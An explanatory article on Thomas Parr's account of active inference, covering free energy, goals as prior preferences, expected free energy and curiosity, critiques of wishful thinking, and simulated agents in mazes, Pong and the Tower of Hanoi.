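# Thomas Parr on agency and goal-directed behaviour as inference

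## Parr's work and the basic ideas of active inference

Active inference is a theory of perception, action and planning that Karl Friston of University College London developed in neuroscience. Its central claim is that an agent acts by inferring what it will do. The agent has a probabilistic model of how the world produces what it senses and of what its own actions would change. The model represents the agent's goals as outcomes it expects. On this view, a hungry person expects to be fed soon and works out which course of action would fulfil that expectation.

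Thomas Parr, who has done much to present the theory in a usable form, is a practising physician and theoretician. According to UX Magazine's *Thomas Parr*, he completed a medical degree and a PhD at University College London, where he worked with Friston, and then took up a clinical fellowship in neurology at Oxford. His doctoral research modelled what eye movements contribute to seeing, and how they go wrong in visual neglect, a disorder in which patients fail to attend to part of the space around them. Oxford's clinical academic graduate school, OUCAGS (2025), lists later work on Parkinson's disease, in which Parr treats the irregular rhythm of repeated movements as a breakdown of the brain's internal clock.

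The standard statement of the theory is the textbook *Active Inference* (Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, 2022), which is meant to explain the mathematics and then show readers how to build simulations with it and fit them to experimental data. Friston says in the preface that he wrote little of the book and credits the text to Parr and Giovanni Pezzulo, a cognitive scientist in Rome. He says the aim is to "embrace" behavioural psychology, decision theory and reinforcement learning (methods by which an agent learns to act so as to maximise accumulated reward) within one framework, not to replace them. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) had already taken this line in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, offering the theory as a tool for bringing out the assumptions behind more specific models. This aim is more demanding than it sounds, because it requires showing that each of the other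 approaches follows from active inference under some stated assumption.

Parr and his co-authors reach active inference by two routes, which they call the low road and the high road. The low road begins with the Bayesian brain, the hypothesis that brains interpret their senses by the rules of probability, and extends it to action and planning. The high road begins with the biological question of how a living thing persists in surroundings that tend to disperse it. Both lead to the same quantity, variational free energy.

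### The low road: an apple that jumps

Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in the 1860s that perception is unconscious inference from sensations to their causes. Parr and colleagues illustrate the modern version with a person who is fairly sure that an object in front of her is an apple, though it might be a frog. The object's identity is a hidden state, a feature of the world that she cannot observe directly. Her observation is whether it jumps or keeps still. Her prior is the probability she gives each hidden state before she looks, 0.9 for the apple and 0.1 for the frog. Her likelihood is how probable she thinks each observation is given each hidden state. She thinks a frog jumps with probability 0.81 and an apple with probability 0.01. The prior and likelihood together make up her generative model.

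When the thing jumps, she uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs. She multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.009 for the apple and 0.081 for the frog, and then rescales the two products so that they add up to one. This gives her posterior, the probabilities she should hold after the observation: 0.1 for the apple and 0.9 for the frog, the reverse of her prior.

Before rescaling, the products add up to 0.09, which is the overall probability of seeing a jump under her model. Surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 2.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and it measures how badly a model fits an observation. The surprise would have been only 0.2 nats if she had been certain of a frog beforehand, and 4.6 nats if she had been certain of an apple. In the second case, she would still have believed in the apple after the jump, because no evidence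 can change a prior of one.

So surprise is different from a change of mind. Parr and colleagues measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average difference between the log probabilities that two distributions assign, with the average taken under the first. It is never negative, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. The divergence from her prior to her posterior is about 1.8 nats, and for the person with the unshakeable belief in apples it is zero. Neither number measures a feeling, and Lundh (2026), in *Book review*, warns psychologists about this because people often welcome a pleasant surprise in the everyday sense.

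Good inference can still reach a false conclusion. If the object is a clockwork toy, which her model doesn't include, she can at best pick the better of two wrong answers. Parr and colleagues therefore distinguish the agent's generative model from the generative process, which is whatever in the world actually produces the observations. They call inference optimal when it is the best possible given the agent's model and limited computing resources.

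### Free energy as a bound on surprise

With two hypotheses the sum is trivial. With the enormous number of hidden states that a brain would have to consider, nobody can add up all the products, and without the total there is neither a surprise nor an exact posterior. Variational inference, a method from statistics, gets round this by starting with a manageable guess at the posterior, written Q(x), and improving it. The score to be lowered is the variational free energy:

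F = Σₓ Q(x) [ln Q(x) − ln P(x, y)]

Here y is the observation, x runs over the hidden states, and P(x, y) is the generative model. The agent has access to all of these. Like many other sources, *Polyphonic Intelligence* (2026), a paper on agents with several models, writes F as an expected energy minus an entropy. The energy is the average of −ln P(x, y) under Q. Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution, and it is high when the distribution spreads its probability widely. Lowering F thus favours beliefs that agree with the model and are no more definite than they need to be.

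The link to surprise takes one step. By the product rule of probability, P(x, y) equals P(x | y) times P(y). Putting that into the formula gives

F = KL[Q(x) ‖ P(x | y)] − ln P(y)

The last term is the surprise. The term before it is the KL divergence between the agent's belief and the exact posterior, which measures the error in the belief. Since a divergence cannot be negative, the free energy F is never less than the surprise, and the two are equal when the belief matches the posterior exactly. The example of the apple and the frog illustrates this with numbers for four beliefs that the person might hold after the jump.

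| Belief after the jump | Free energy (nats) | Surprise (nats) | Charge for error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple 0.9, frog 0.1 (no change) | 4.17 | 2.41 | 1.76 |
| Apple 0.5, frog 0.5 | 2.92 | 2.41 | 0.51 |
| Apple 0.1, frog 0.9 (exact posterior) | 2.41 | 2.41 | 0 |
| Frog for certain | 2.51 | 2.41 | 0.11 |

In the bottom row, certainty about the frog accounts for the jump better than the exact posterior does, but it has a higher free energy. Free energy also equals complexity, the divergence of the new belief from the prior, minus accuracy, the average log probability that the belief gives to the observation. Becoming certain improves accuracy by 0.44 nats but adds 0.54 nats to complexity, so she has changed her belief more than one jump warrants.

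### Changing beliefs and changing the world

The surprise column of the table stays the same because she has already seen the jump, and revising her beliefs can't make it more probable under her original model. Perception can only remove the penalty for error. To lower the surprise itself, she has to act to get a different observation. She might turn to the nearest apple tree, where the things she sees keep still. Her original model gives stillness a probability of 0.91, which is a surprise of only 0.09 nats. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, regard bringing perception and action under one objective as one of the theory's key innovations.

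Learning also lowers free energy. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) lists it alongside perception and action. In learning, the agent changes the parameters of its model, for example by revising its estimate of how often frogs jump. The textbook describes learning as perception on a slower timescale.

Parr and colleagues concede that changing one's mind is a more natural response to the frog than looking away. Their better example is a man who expects his body temperature to stay within its usual range but senses that he is too hot. Revising the expectation would do him no good, so he opens a window. The choice between the two responses depends on confidence. The woman gives up her belief about the apple because she holds it loosely, but the man's survival depends on his expectation about his temperature, so he holds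 it firmly and changes the world to fit it. Such a firm expectation functions as a goal, which is why the theory represents goals as prior preferences.

Active inference also applies to the control of muscles. Suppose the woman reaches for an apple. According to the theory, her brain predicts what her arm would feel like if it were reaching, rather than issuing a motor command in the usual sense. The sensors in her muscles signal that the arm is at rest, and reflexes in the spinal cord remove the mismatch by moving the arm. She must briefly give little weight to the evidence that her arm is still, or she would correct the prediction instead of moving. Parr and colleagues suggest that a failure to reduce the weight of this evidence could leave a person unable to start a movement, a suggestion related to Parr's clinical interests.

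All this concerns observations that the agent already has. To choose between walking to the orchard and walking to the pond, she must consider what she has yet to see. The theory calls each possible sequence of actions a policy and treats it as a hypothesis about how she will behave. She gives more probability to policies with a low expected free energy, a score computed from their predicted outcomes. This treatment of planning does not follow from the bound on surprise alone, and *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an additional step beyond the reflex-like fulfilment of predictions.

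### The high road: staying in one piece

An organism can survive in only a few of the conditions it could be in. A fish has to stay in water, and a human body has to stay close to a certain temperature. If a model gives high probability to those conditions, then being outside them is surprising in the technical sense, and an organism that persists must keep its surprise low on average. Entropy is average surprise, so the organism must keep its states within a narrow range.

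Parr and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated systems that start from the same place and undergo equally large random disturbances. In one, the average motion leads back towards the probable region, and the system keeps its form. In the other, the motion is unrelated to surprise, and the system drifts off without limit. They restrict active inference to systems of the first kind and also require a boundary, called a Markov blanket. This is a set of variables, such as the states of sense organs and muscles, through which every influence between inside and outside must pass. Given such a boundary, the inside comes to carry information about the outside, and one can describe its changes as inference.

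Da Costa and colleagues separate the free energy principle, which follows from assumptions about systems that persist, from the process theory, which is a hypothesis about the computations that brains carry out. The high road supports the principle, but it does not show that any particular organism computes a free energy. That requires evidence from brains and behaviour. Lundh's main difficulty with the book concerns this distinction. He doubts that a bacterium has beliefs about how likely events are, because such beliefs seem to need a richer capacity for representation than a single cell has. If "belief" only means a probability distribution that describes the cell's states, his doubt is much weaker, but so is the suggestion that the cell is doing something like what people do.

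Readers new to the high road often also object that a creature trying to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay there, a worry Lundh takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Lundh answers that surprise is always relative to a model, and that human models favour light and exploration; some cave animals do settle in the dark. The answer is sound, but it means that "organisms minimise surprise" predicts very little about a given animal until somebody has written down the animal's model. Friston, in his preface, calls getting that model right the big challenge.

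### The parts of the discrete model

Planning is usually modelled as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which time moves in steps, each hidden state depends on the previous one and on what the agent does, and the agent sees observations but not the hidden states. Parr and colleagues specify such a model with five arrays of numbers, each named by a letter. In the running example, the person now wants an apple and can walk to the orchard or to the pond.

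| Letter | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The probability of each observation in each hidden state | Frogs jump with probability 0.81, apples with 0.01 |
| B | The probability of moving from one hidden state to another under each action | The pond makes a frog likelier, the orchard an apple |
| C | Prior preferences over observations | She expects to find something that keeps still |
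| D | Beliefs about the initial hidden state | Apple 0.9, frog 0.1 |
| E | Habits: how probable each policy is before any deliberation | She usually walks to the orchard |

On this account, a habit begins as deliberate choice. The agent repeatedly follows a policy that serves its goals, learns that it tends to behave that way, and later gives the policy a high probability without working through the consequences again. Habit and deliberation then both contribute to a policy's probability.

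Researchers still use models of this kind. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) starts from one, with preferences over hidden states as well as observations. The notation varies more between papers than the ideas do. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), C stands for beliefs about paths, or how hidden states change, and both D and E describe initial conditions, so copying a formula from one paper into another can easily introduce errors.

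## Goals as prior preferences, and how plans are scored

C, one of the five arrays in the discrete model, holds the agent's goals. It gives a probability to every outcome the agent might observe, with higher probabilities for outcomes the agent wants more. For a rat in a small maze, C might be 0.70 for finding a reward, 0.13 for seeing a green cue, 0.13 for seeing a blue cue and 0.04 for finding nothing.

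The 0.70 is a preference rather than a forecast. The rat does not work it out from evidence, and it stays the same whichever way the rat considers turning. The rat's predictions form a separate distribution that depends on the plan, and much of planning is finding a plan whose predicted outcomes come close to C. Da Costa and colleagues describe such preferences as an optimism bias. The agent's model treats the sensations the agent prefers as likely, which makes the plans that lead to them more plausible.

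### Log probability as utility

The logarithms of the four probabilities are −0.36, −2.04, −2.04 and −3.22. These log preferences serve the same purpose as utilities in decision theory. To compare plans, the rat averages them over the outcomes it predicts for each plan. Free energy also consists of log probabilities, so goals and evidence are measured in the same unit, the nat. A modeller who starts with utilities can turn them into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one.

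Rescaling cancels any constant added to every utility, but doubling every utility makes C more sharply peaked. Doubling would not change the agent's choices in standard decision theory, but in active inference the agent weighs log preferences against information. Doubling therefore makes it less curious, meaning less willing to give up reward to learn something.

In a simulation, the modeller usually just writes C down, but it is less clear where an animal's preferences come from. Da Costa and colleagues identify preferences with the distribution of states that a persisting system settles into. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *The lure of free energy*, objects that typical states and desirable ones often differ. Most offspring of many insects die very young without trying to, and animals seek out mating even where it is extremely rare. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex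 systems of humans and AIs, suggests in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, that evolution fixed a few simple expectations, such as a normal body temperature, and that experience supplies the rest. For example, someone who has learned that people wear a jacket in the cold comes to expect to be wearing one outdoors, and that expectation then works as a goal.

### Soft, hard and shaped goals

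Modellers have considerable freedom in specifying C. An agent compares its predictions with C by calculating risk, the KL divergence from the outcomes predicted under a policy to the preferred outcomes. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested how the choice of preferences affects behaviour. Their agents started in the top left corner of a grid of nine squares and had to reach the bottom right corner in four moves. They could see which square they were in but had to learn what each move did. Six of the 256 possible plans succeed.

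A hard goal puts nearly all the preference on the final square, while a soft goal spreads it out, with more on squares nearer the end. Either kind can also be shaped, meaning the agent gets a different C for each time step, which leads it along a path. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents with each of the four combinations for 200 episodes. All the agents with hard, shaped goals succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft, shaped goals took longer and still failed now and then. Without shaping, success fell sharply around episode 50 and then recovered to at least 60 per cent of agents in most episodes, with soft goals doing slightly better than hard ones. But the agents without shaping eventually discovered all six routes, while those with shaping kept to one and learned less about the grid.

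The unshaped agents also scored some failing plans better than successful ones, because they hardly knew where the failing plans led. Suppose that C gives 0.92 to the final square and 0.01 to each of the others. Being certain of ending a step in a wrong square carries a risk of 4.6 nats, but having no idea which of the nine squares it will be carries only 1.9. A successful four-step plan passes through three wrong squares, so its total risk is 13.9 nats, compared with 7.6 for four steps of complete ignorance. Shaping removes the problem by making the agent prefer the intermediate squares at the right moments. Torresan and colleagues point out that the flaw is also useful, since an agent that tries an unfamiliar plan finds out where it leads.

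### Two ways to write the same score

Risk is one part of expected free energy. The other is ambiguity, the uncertainty about what the agent would observe even if it knew the hidden state. With π for a policy, x for hidden states and y for observations, the score for one future step is

G(π) = KL[Q(y | π) ‖ C(y)] + E[H[P(y | x)]]

The first term is the risk and the second is the ambiguity. H is entropy, and E is an average over the states the policy is predicted to bring about. For a longer plan, the agent adds up the scores of the steps. Lower scores are better, so a good plan brings about preferred outcomes and passes through states where observations are dependable.

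Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, also give the score in a second form:

G(π) = −(information gain) − E[ln C(y)]

To see that the two agree, write out the divergence in the first. Risk equals minus the entropy of the predicted observations, minus the expected log preference. Adding ambiguity gives

G(π) = −(H[Q(y | π)] − E[H[P(y | x)]]) − E[ln C(y)]

The bracket holds the agent's total uncertainty about what it will observe, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the hidden state. This difference is called mutual information. It is symmetrical, so it also measures how much the observation can be expected to reduce uncertainty about the state, which is the information gain. When a modeller defines preferences over hidden states, the two forms can differ slightly, because a divergence over states is at least as large as the corresponding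 divergence over outcomes.

In the first form, risk falls to zero only when the predicted outcomes match C exactly. Under the rat's preferences, a guaranteed reward therefore has a risk of 0.36, whereas a lottery that pays out in the proportions 0.70, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.04 has none. If each result of the lottery reveals a hidden state, there is no ambiguity either, and the rat should choose the lottery. If the results are pure chance, ambiguity adds 0.91 and the rat should choose the guaranteed reward. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, identify matching the preferred distribution, which applies as long as ambiguity is small, as a main difference from methods that only seek outcomes of high desired probability.

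### A rat chooses between a cue and a gamble

A simplified version of a maze from Parr and Friston shows how the parts of G can conflict. The correct arm is equally likely to be the left or the right. It gives a reward 90 per cent of the time, and the wrong arm does so 10 per cent of the time. A cue elsewhere in the maze is green if the correct arm is on one side and blue if it is on the other. The rat's preferences are the illustrative numbers given above, and for now it looks only one move ahead.

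If it gambles on an arm, it expects a reward or nothing with equal probability. If it reads the cue, it expects green or blue with equal probability.

| | Gamble on an arm | Read the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1.09 | 1.35 |
| Ambiguity | 0.33 | 0 |
| **Expected free energy, G** | **1.42** | **1.35** |
| Information gain | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Expected log preference | −1.79 | −2.04 |

The cue scores slightly higher overall. Expected log preference alone favours the gamble, at −1.79 against −2.04 for the cue. But the gamble provides only 0.37 nats of information, because finding a reward suggests, without proving, that the rat chose the correct arm. The cue provides 0.69 nats, which resolves all of the rat's uncertainty about two equally likely sides.

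The scores still have to become a choice. The standard rule is a softmax, which exponentiates the negative score of each policy and divides by the total:

P(π) = exp(−γ G(π)) / Σ exp(−γ G(π′))

Here the sum runs over all the policies π′. The number γ is the precision, or how sharply the agent favours the better scores. With γ at 1, the cue gets a probability of 0.35 and each arm 0.33, so the rat barely favours the cue. With γ at 10, the cue gets 0.51 and each arm 0.25. Da Costa and colleagues link precision to confidence and to the firing of dopamine neurons. In the full model, the agent also considers its habits and how well each policy explains its observations so far. Then it usually takes the action with the most total probability across all the policies that call for it. Without this last rule, many of the unshaped agents in the grid would have failed, because a bad plan had the best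 individual score, but the six good plans together had more probability.

Suppose the rat reads the cue and learns which arm is correct. That arm now has a G of 0.64, against 2.93 for the wrong arm and 2.04 for staying at the cue. Information gain is zero for all three options, so their scores differ only because of the rat's preferences.

A small change in the prior preferences can reverse the rat's choice of the cue. If the modeller moves 0.01 from each colour to "nothing", the gamble scores 1.22 and the cue 1.43, so the rat goes straight for an arm. Expected free energy puts curiosity and reward on one scale, but the modeller still has to choose the preferences.

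### The 2019 simulation

In the full maze, the simulated agent can be in four places: the centre (where it starts), the left arm, the right arm and the place with the informative cue. The centre also shows green or blue, but at random, so the colour there is uninformative. Once the agent enters the left or right arm, it cannot leave. It can make two moves, which gives ten policies. In two of them, it enters an arm on the first move and stays there. In the other eight, it first stays in the centre or goes to the cue, then chooses any of the four places. It prefers the reward to either colour and either colour to nothing.

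Parr and Friston ran the maze with two agents whose goals entered the calculation in different ways. Both agents went first to the informative cue, saw green, inferred that the reward was on the right, moved to the right arm and found it.

The first agent's model of how observations arise does not include C. C affects only G, which sets the prior probability of each policy. This agent therefore needs two quantities, variational free energy for its beliefs about hidden states and expected free energy for its plans. Explaining why an agent should expect to follow policies with a low G requires a separate argument.

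The second agent minimises a single quantity, generalised free energy. It treats future observations as hidden variables, and C enters its generative model directly, next to the likelihood. For observations already made, C is flat and generalised free energy reduces to ordinary variational free energy. For each future step, it is the sum of risk, ambiguity and complexity. Complexity here measures the difference between the states the agent believes it will be in and those that its knowledge of the maze predicts. In effect, the agent can shift its beliefs about the future towards what it wants, but complexity increases as those beliefs move away from what the maze predicts.

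At the start, both agents expected to visit the cue next. After that, the first expected to stay there, while the second expected to end up in one of the arms that might hold a reward. The second also assigned a slightly higher probability than the first to being in an arm after one move. These differences faded as observations came in.

The small example suggests why the first agent expected to stay. Given what the rat knows at the start, staying at the cue for a second step scores 1.35 and stepping into an arm scores 1.42. The calculation ignores what the rat will have learned by then, a limitation that later work on planning addresses. The second agent forecast more accurately because it favours preferred outcomes, not because it foresaw what it would learn from the cue.

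The agreement in behaviour need not hold in other cases. Suppose the rat applies the generalised score to a single move into the left arm, starting from even odds about where the reward is. The score is lowest when the rat assigns a probability of 0.81 to the reward being on the left. This belief adds 0.20 nats of complexity but reduces risk from 1.09 to 0.52. The gamble now scores 1.05, which is better than the cue's 1.35, so the rat gambles. When it considers the right arm, the same calculation leads it to believe that the reward is on the right.

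### The charge of wishful thinking

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks active inference has a problem in its foundations. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), he observes that people can want something without expecting it and expect something without wanting it, and he finds this common-sense fact deeply incompatible with active inference. An agent that represents its goals as expectations seems bound to confuse wanting with expecting.

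Schwarz points out that when he reaches for a slice of pizza, he knows he is not yet eating it. If he believed the pizza was already in his mouth, he could hardly find it on the plate. To avoid this problem, he suggests using one probability distribution for what the agent believes and another for what it wants.

The first agent in the maze already works this way. When the rat considers a gamble, its preferences (C) assign the reward a probability of 0.70, while its prediction assigns 0.50, and the difference contributes to the risk. Byrnes's objection to this version is mostly about wording. "Prior preference" is a misleading name for something that evidence never revises, and Kulveit himself calls the related term "fixed prior" an unfortunate choice.

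The drawback of this repair is that the agent no longer does everything by minimising one quantity. Gottwald and Braun argue that action and perception in this popular version minimise two different free energies, and that this separation is a design choice that does not follow from variational inference. Generalised free energy restores the single quantity but also brings back the optimism.

In Parr and Friston's equations, C is flat for observations already made, so the rule for updating beliefs about past and present states contains no preference term. A rat that found nothing does not come to believe that it found a reward. This answers the crudest form of the objection, that an agent would hallucinate success. It doesn't answer all of it, because the same rule contains a term for the next state, and beliefs about the next state are biased. Parr and Friston say that this distortion reaches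 back from the future to the present. When the evidence is ambiguous, an agent's beliefs about its current situation can therefore lean towards what it hopes will follow.

They defend this optimism as useful, writing that we would have no reason to shop for ingredients if we didn't believe we would end up eating dinner. Their own simulation counts against this, since the first agent expected to stay at the cue and still went on to collect the reward. It needed a preference for the reward and a way of comparing plans, but it didn't need to predict that it would get the reward.

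Kulveit accepts this criticism and treats it as a prediction. In his conversation with Filan, he says that a brain built this way should do some wishful thinking by default. For example, someone who badly hopes to see a friend might more easily mistake a stranger's face for the friend's. He thinks this difficulty in separating wishes from expectations could explain many of the biases psychologists have catalogued.

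This is a reasonable reply about people, who do think wishfully. But the biases would be evidence for the theory only if they followed the pattern in the equations, with the strongest distortion in beliefs about the future and little or none in beliefs that observation has settled. Pessimism is harder to explain. A student who dreads failing an exam and is convinced she will fail has a bias that runs against her preferences, and neither of the 2019 schemes produces it without a further assumption about what she has learned to expect.

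## Agency as planning with a model of consequences

Active inference explains some actions without appealing to planning. When the woman in the earlier example reaches for an apple, her reflexes fulfil a prediction about her arm, and she doesn't have to compare reaching with anything else she might do. The rat has to compare its options because going to the cue or to either arm of the maze leads to a different future, and it can have only one of them.

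Pezzulo and colleagues describe a simulated eye-movement task that needs both kinds of action. The participant looks at a cross while a target appears to one side and then vanishes. After a delay, a signal prompts her to look where the target was. She prefers the feedback "correct", and her model predicts this feedback only if she looks at the remembered place, so she plans to look there. The plan supplies a prediction of what she will feel from her eye muscles. A reflex, which could not have chosen where to look, then moves her eyes to fulfil that prediction.

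An agent cannot plan using variational free energy alone, because it calculates that quantity from observations and has none from the future. In their 2025 survey of Friston's equations, Parr and colleagues therefore score policies by expected free energy. Showing why an agent should use this score and no other requires a further argument.

### An argument by contradiction

Parr and Friston offer a reductio ad absurdum, which assumes the opposite of its conclusion and derives a contradiction:

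1. The creature minimises free energy, both in forming beliefs and in acting.
2. It infers what it will do and then does it, so it needs prior beliefs about its own policies.
3. Suppose it does not expect to choose policies that minimise free energy.
4. It will then infer, and pursue, policies that do not minimise free energy.
5. In that case it is not a creature that minimises free energy, which contradicts the first premise.

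They conclude that the creature must expect to choose policies with a low expected free energy.

The reductio works only if "minimises free energy" means the same thing throughout. If it refers to observations already made, there is no contradiction. A rat with a fixed belief that it wanders at random can still fit its beliefs to everything it has seen, so that its free energy is as low as its model permits. It may starve, but it has made no error of inference. To get the contradiction, we must also assume that the creature keeps its free energy low over time. That is plausible for a living thing, but it requires a measure of free energy for future observations, and the choice of measure is left open in the reductio.

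Parr and Friston work out what happens if the agent uses only the data it has. Before the first observation, policies then differ, apart from habit, only in the complexity of the agent's beliefs about future states. They call this result unsatisfying, because the agent knows that observations are coming and the calculation ignores them. If the rat believes what its model of the maze predicts, and its approximations introduce no errors, complexity is zero for both the cue and the gamble, so the choice depends only on habit. Parr and Friston then substitute a prior that favours policies with a low G. The problem with the first calculation motivates this change, but they introduce the formula for G as a definition.

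### Where the curiosity comes from

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, asked what the natural extension of free energy into the future would be. They wanted a quantity that compares the agent's posterior with its generative model, as variational free energy does. They also wanted it never to fall below the expected surprise, measured against the preferred outcomes, so that lowering it would keep surprise in check. Their candidate is the free energy of the future, or FEF. Set beside expected free energy, it looks almost the same:

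FEF(π) = E[ln Q(x | y) − ln P̃(x, y)]

G(π) = E[ln Q(x | π) − ln P̃(x, y)]

P̃ is a model of the future that the modeller has biased towards the preferred outcomes, and E averages over the states and observations the agent predicts. FEF contains the agent's belief about the hidden state after an observation, while G contains its belief before the observation. The average difference between the two log probabilities is the information gain, so G is FEF minus the information gain.

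The earlier choice between the cue and the gamble shows how much this subtraction matters. The table also includes the free energy of the expected future, an alternative that Millidge and colleagues propose. Lower scores are better.

| Score | Gamble on an arm | Read the cue | The rat's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | 1.79 | 2.04 | Gamble |
| Expected free energy, G | 1.42 | 1.35 | Cue |
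| Free energy of the expected future | 1.09 | 1.35 | Gamble |

If the rat's inferences are exact, FEF equals the average surprise of the outcomes relative to C, and the rat gambles. When information gains of 0.37 and 0.69 are subtracted, the rat goes to the cue instead. Its curiosity comes from the subtracted term, not from extending free energy into the future. The subtraction also makes G lower than the expected surprise, so an agent can lower G without lowering the surprise.

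This rat is merely indifferent to information, so Millidge and colleagues' further claim that FEF actively discourages exploration is too strong here. They don't object to using G in practice, since exploring often means giving something up now for a later benefit.

Millidge and colleagues propose measuring the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it desires, over states and observations together. Once an observation arrives, this divergence becomes ordinary variational free energy, so the agent can perceive and plan with one quantity. It has the same information-gain term as G, and they expect it to produce the same exploratory behaviour. But it doesn't penalise ambiguity, and in the maze it reduces to risk alone, so the rat gambles.

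Generalised free energy, which Parr and Friston had published a year earlier, is a partial reply. Since it already covers future observations, the agent needs no special prior favouring policies with a low G.

It does not explain the curiosity, which depends on an unusual entropy term. The ordinary joint entropy of states and observations uses the logarithm of their joint probability. Parr and Friston also average over the joint distribution, but they use the logarithms of the two separate probabilities. The two versions differ by the mutual information, which is the information gain. With the ordinary entropy, and beliefs that follow the maze, the rat's scores return to 1.79 and 2.04. Parr and Friston state that the epistemic part of their quantity depends on this difference between the entropies.

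### What the 2026 derivations add

In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) start from plain variational inference about the future, in a model that includes preferences, and work out what must be added to get planning with expected free energy. One addition penalises uncertainty about which action to take in a given state. Without it, the agent can come to believe in lucky events that no policy could ensure, as the rat did when it inferred that the reward was in whichever arm it was considering. The other additions are entropy terms for observations and transitions, which supply the expected free energy. In three grid worlds, agents with all the additions did better than agents that lacked either the penalty or the entropy terms.

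Nuijten and colleagues prove that the entropy terms are equivalent to putting "epistemic priors" into the model, so planning with expected free energy is variational inference on a suitably altered model. The proof does not show that a creature which minimises free energy must have the altered model. Curiosity is therefore something a designer has to add, though it is reasonable to do so. The epistemic priors are also odd, since they depend on the beliefs the agent is still working out. Nuijten and colleagues themselves attribute everything specific to active inference to the choice of corrections, which supports the objection of Millidge and colleagues.

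An agent with a good way of scoring plans can still choose badly if it considers only fixed sequences of actions. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, give the example of a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. "Enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right" are both poor plans. A good plan is "enter, then take whichever passage is open", but this is not a fixed sequence, so the agent never considers it. The simulated rat that expected to stay at the cue had the same limitation. Sophisticated inference, a recursive form of active inference, removes this limitation by working out what the agent would believe and do after each possible observation.

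Nuijten and de Vries tested this in a maze where moves work reliably only if the agent keeps a control knob fully up. At lower settings, the agent is likely to fall into a safe place worth 0.33. With the knob up, the right goal is worth 1 and a wrong location is worth −1. A cue identifies the goal but leaves the agent at a random location, so it has to adapt its route. Agents without an epistemic term did not look for the cue, and agents whose later actions could not depend on later states did not use it reliably. Sophisticated inference solved the maze, as did an agent with epistemic priors and a joint belief about future states and actions, which does not need to search a tree of possibilities. Nuijten and de Vries claim that the two methods can represent the same contingent plans, but not that they always behave alike.

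### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023), which Parr co-authored, uses planning to distinguish grades of behaviour. It responds to a dispute over a 2022 experiment in which living neurons in a dish learned to play the video game Pong. The experimenters had called this behaviour sentient, and others objected to the word.

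Friston and colleagues call behaviour reactive if a system makes its predicted sensations come true without anticipating what will follow. They call it sentient if the system chooses actions by their expected consequences for its senses, which means choosing by G. Behaviour is intentional if the system also aims at a particular hidden state and avoids actions that would put that state out of reach. They suggest that a thermostat is reactive, that insects might be sentient in this sense and that mammals might be intentional. They leave open whether any of this bears on subjective experience.

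The simulated agents act intentionally by reasoning backwards from a goal. An agent finds every state from which it could reach the goal in one move, then every state from which it could reach one of those, and so on until the list includes its current state. It then heavily penalises any move that leads off the path to the goal. This takes little computation because the agent only has to record whether each transition is possible.

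In the Pong simulation, a ball bounces around a box five units by six, and the agent can move a paddle one unit at a time. It receives 30 on-or-off signals and at first doesn't know what they mean or that it controls the paddle. If it misses the ball, it gets random input, as the neurons did. It gets no reward for a hit. It learns that misses lead to unpredictable signals. This ambiguity gives misses a high G, so the agent starts to avoid them. In a run of 512 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time, it missed every ball for about 150 steps and then managed rallies of up to seven hits.

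In a wider and shallower box, eight units by four, learning took about twice as long and no rally exceeded four hits, because the agent did not look far enough ahead to get the paddle into position. When Friston and colleagues gave it the intention of being in states where it hits the ball, it produced rallies of four to six hits after about a minute and played fluently after three minutes. Only the early rallies can be compared fairly, because the run without intentions lasted just two minutes. The living neurons never played so fluently, so Friston and colleagues suggest that the neurons' behaviour was sentient but not intentional.

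The grid-world agent could sense only whether its current square was white or black, and it preferred to avoid black. It explored the whole maze out of curiosity in 256 steps, avoiding squares it had already visited until it had seen them all. Friston and colleagues then gave it a destination. When its preference against black squares was mild, it took a short cut across one. When the preference was stronger, it took a route of about 20 steps around it. The agent planned by searching backwards from its goal, over at most 32 steps.

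Their version of the Tower of Hanoi has four coloured balls on three towers, with 360 possible arrangements. Two agents, both looking only one step ahead, attempted the same 100 problems with up to 12 moves per problem. The agent that preferred to see the target arrangement solved problems that needed up to four moves and failed on the longer ones. The agent that treated the target as its intended state solved all 100, including some that needed eight moves or more.

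The agent that failed also had a goal, so the large difference in performance doesn't come from one agent having an intention and the other lacking one. In this puzzle the agent sees every ball, so it matters little whether the goal is an observation or a hidden state. The successful agent's advantage was a backward search that could cover 64 moves. A "sentient" agent could solve the same problems by looking far enough ahead, but this would take much more computation. The experiment shows that backward search is efficient when the agent knows exactly what its goal is and what each move does. Friston and colleagues acknowledge both conditions.

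### Testing the definitions on a thermostat

A simple thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees fits the definition of reactive behaviour. One could also describe it as choosing whichever setting, on or off, will bring the room closer to 19 degrees. Both descriptions predict the same switching in a normal house, but they predict different switching if an electrician installs a cooler in place of the heater. The simple thermostat would leave the cooler on as the room got colder, while a device that had learned the consequences of its actions, and went on learning, would turn it off.

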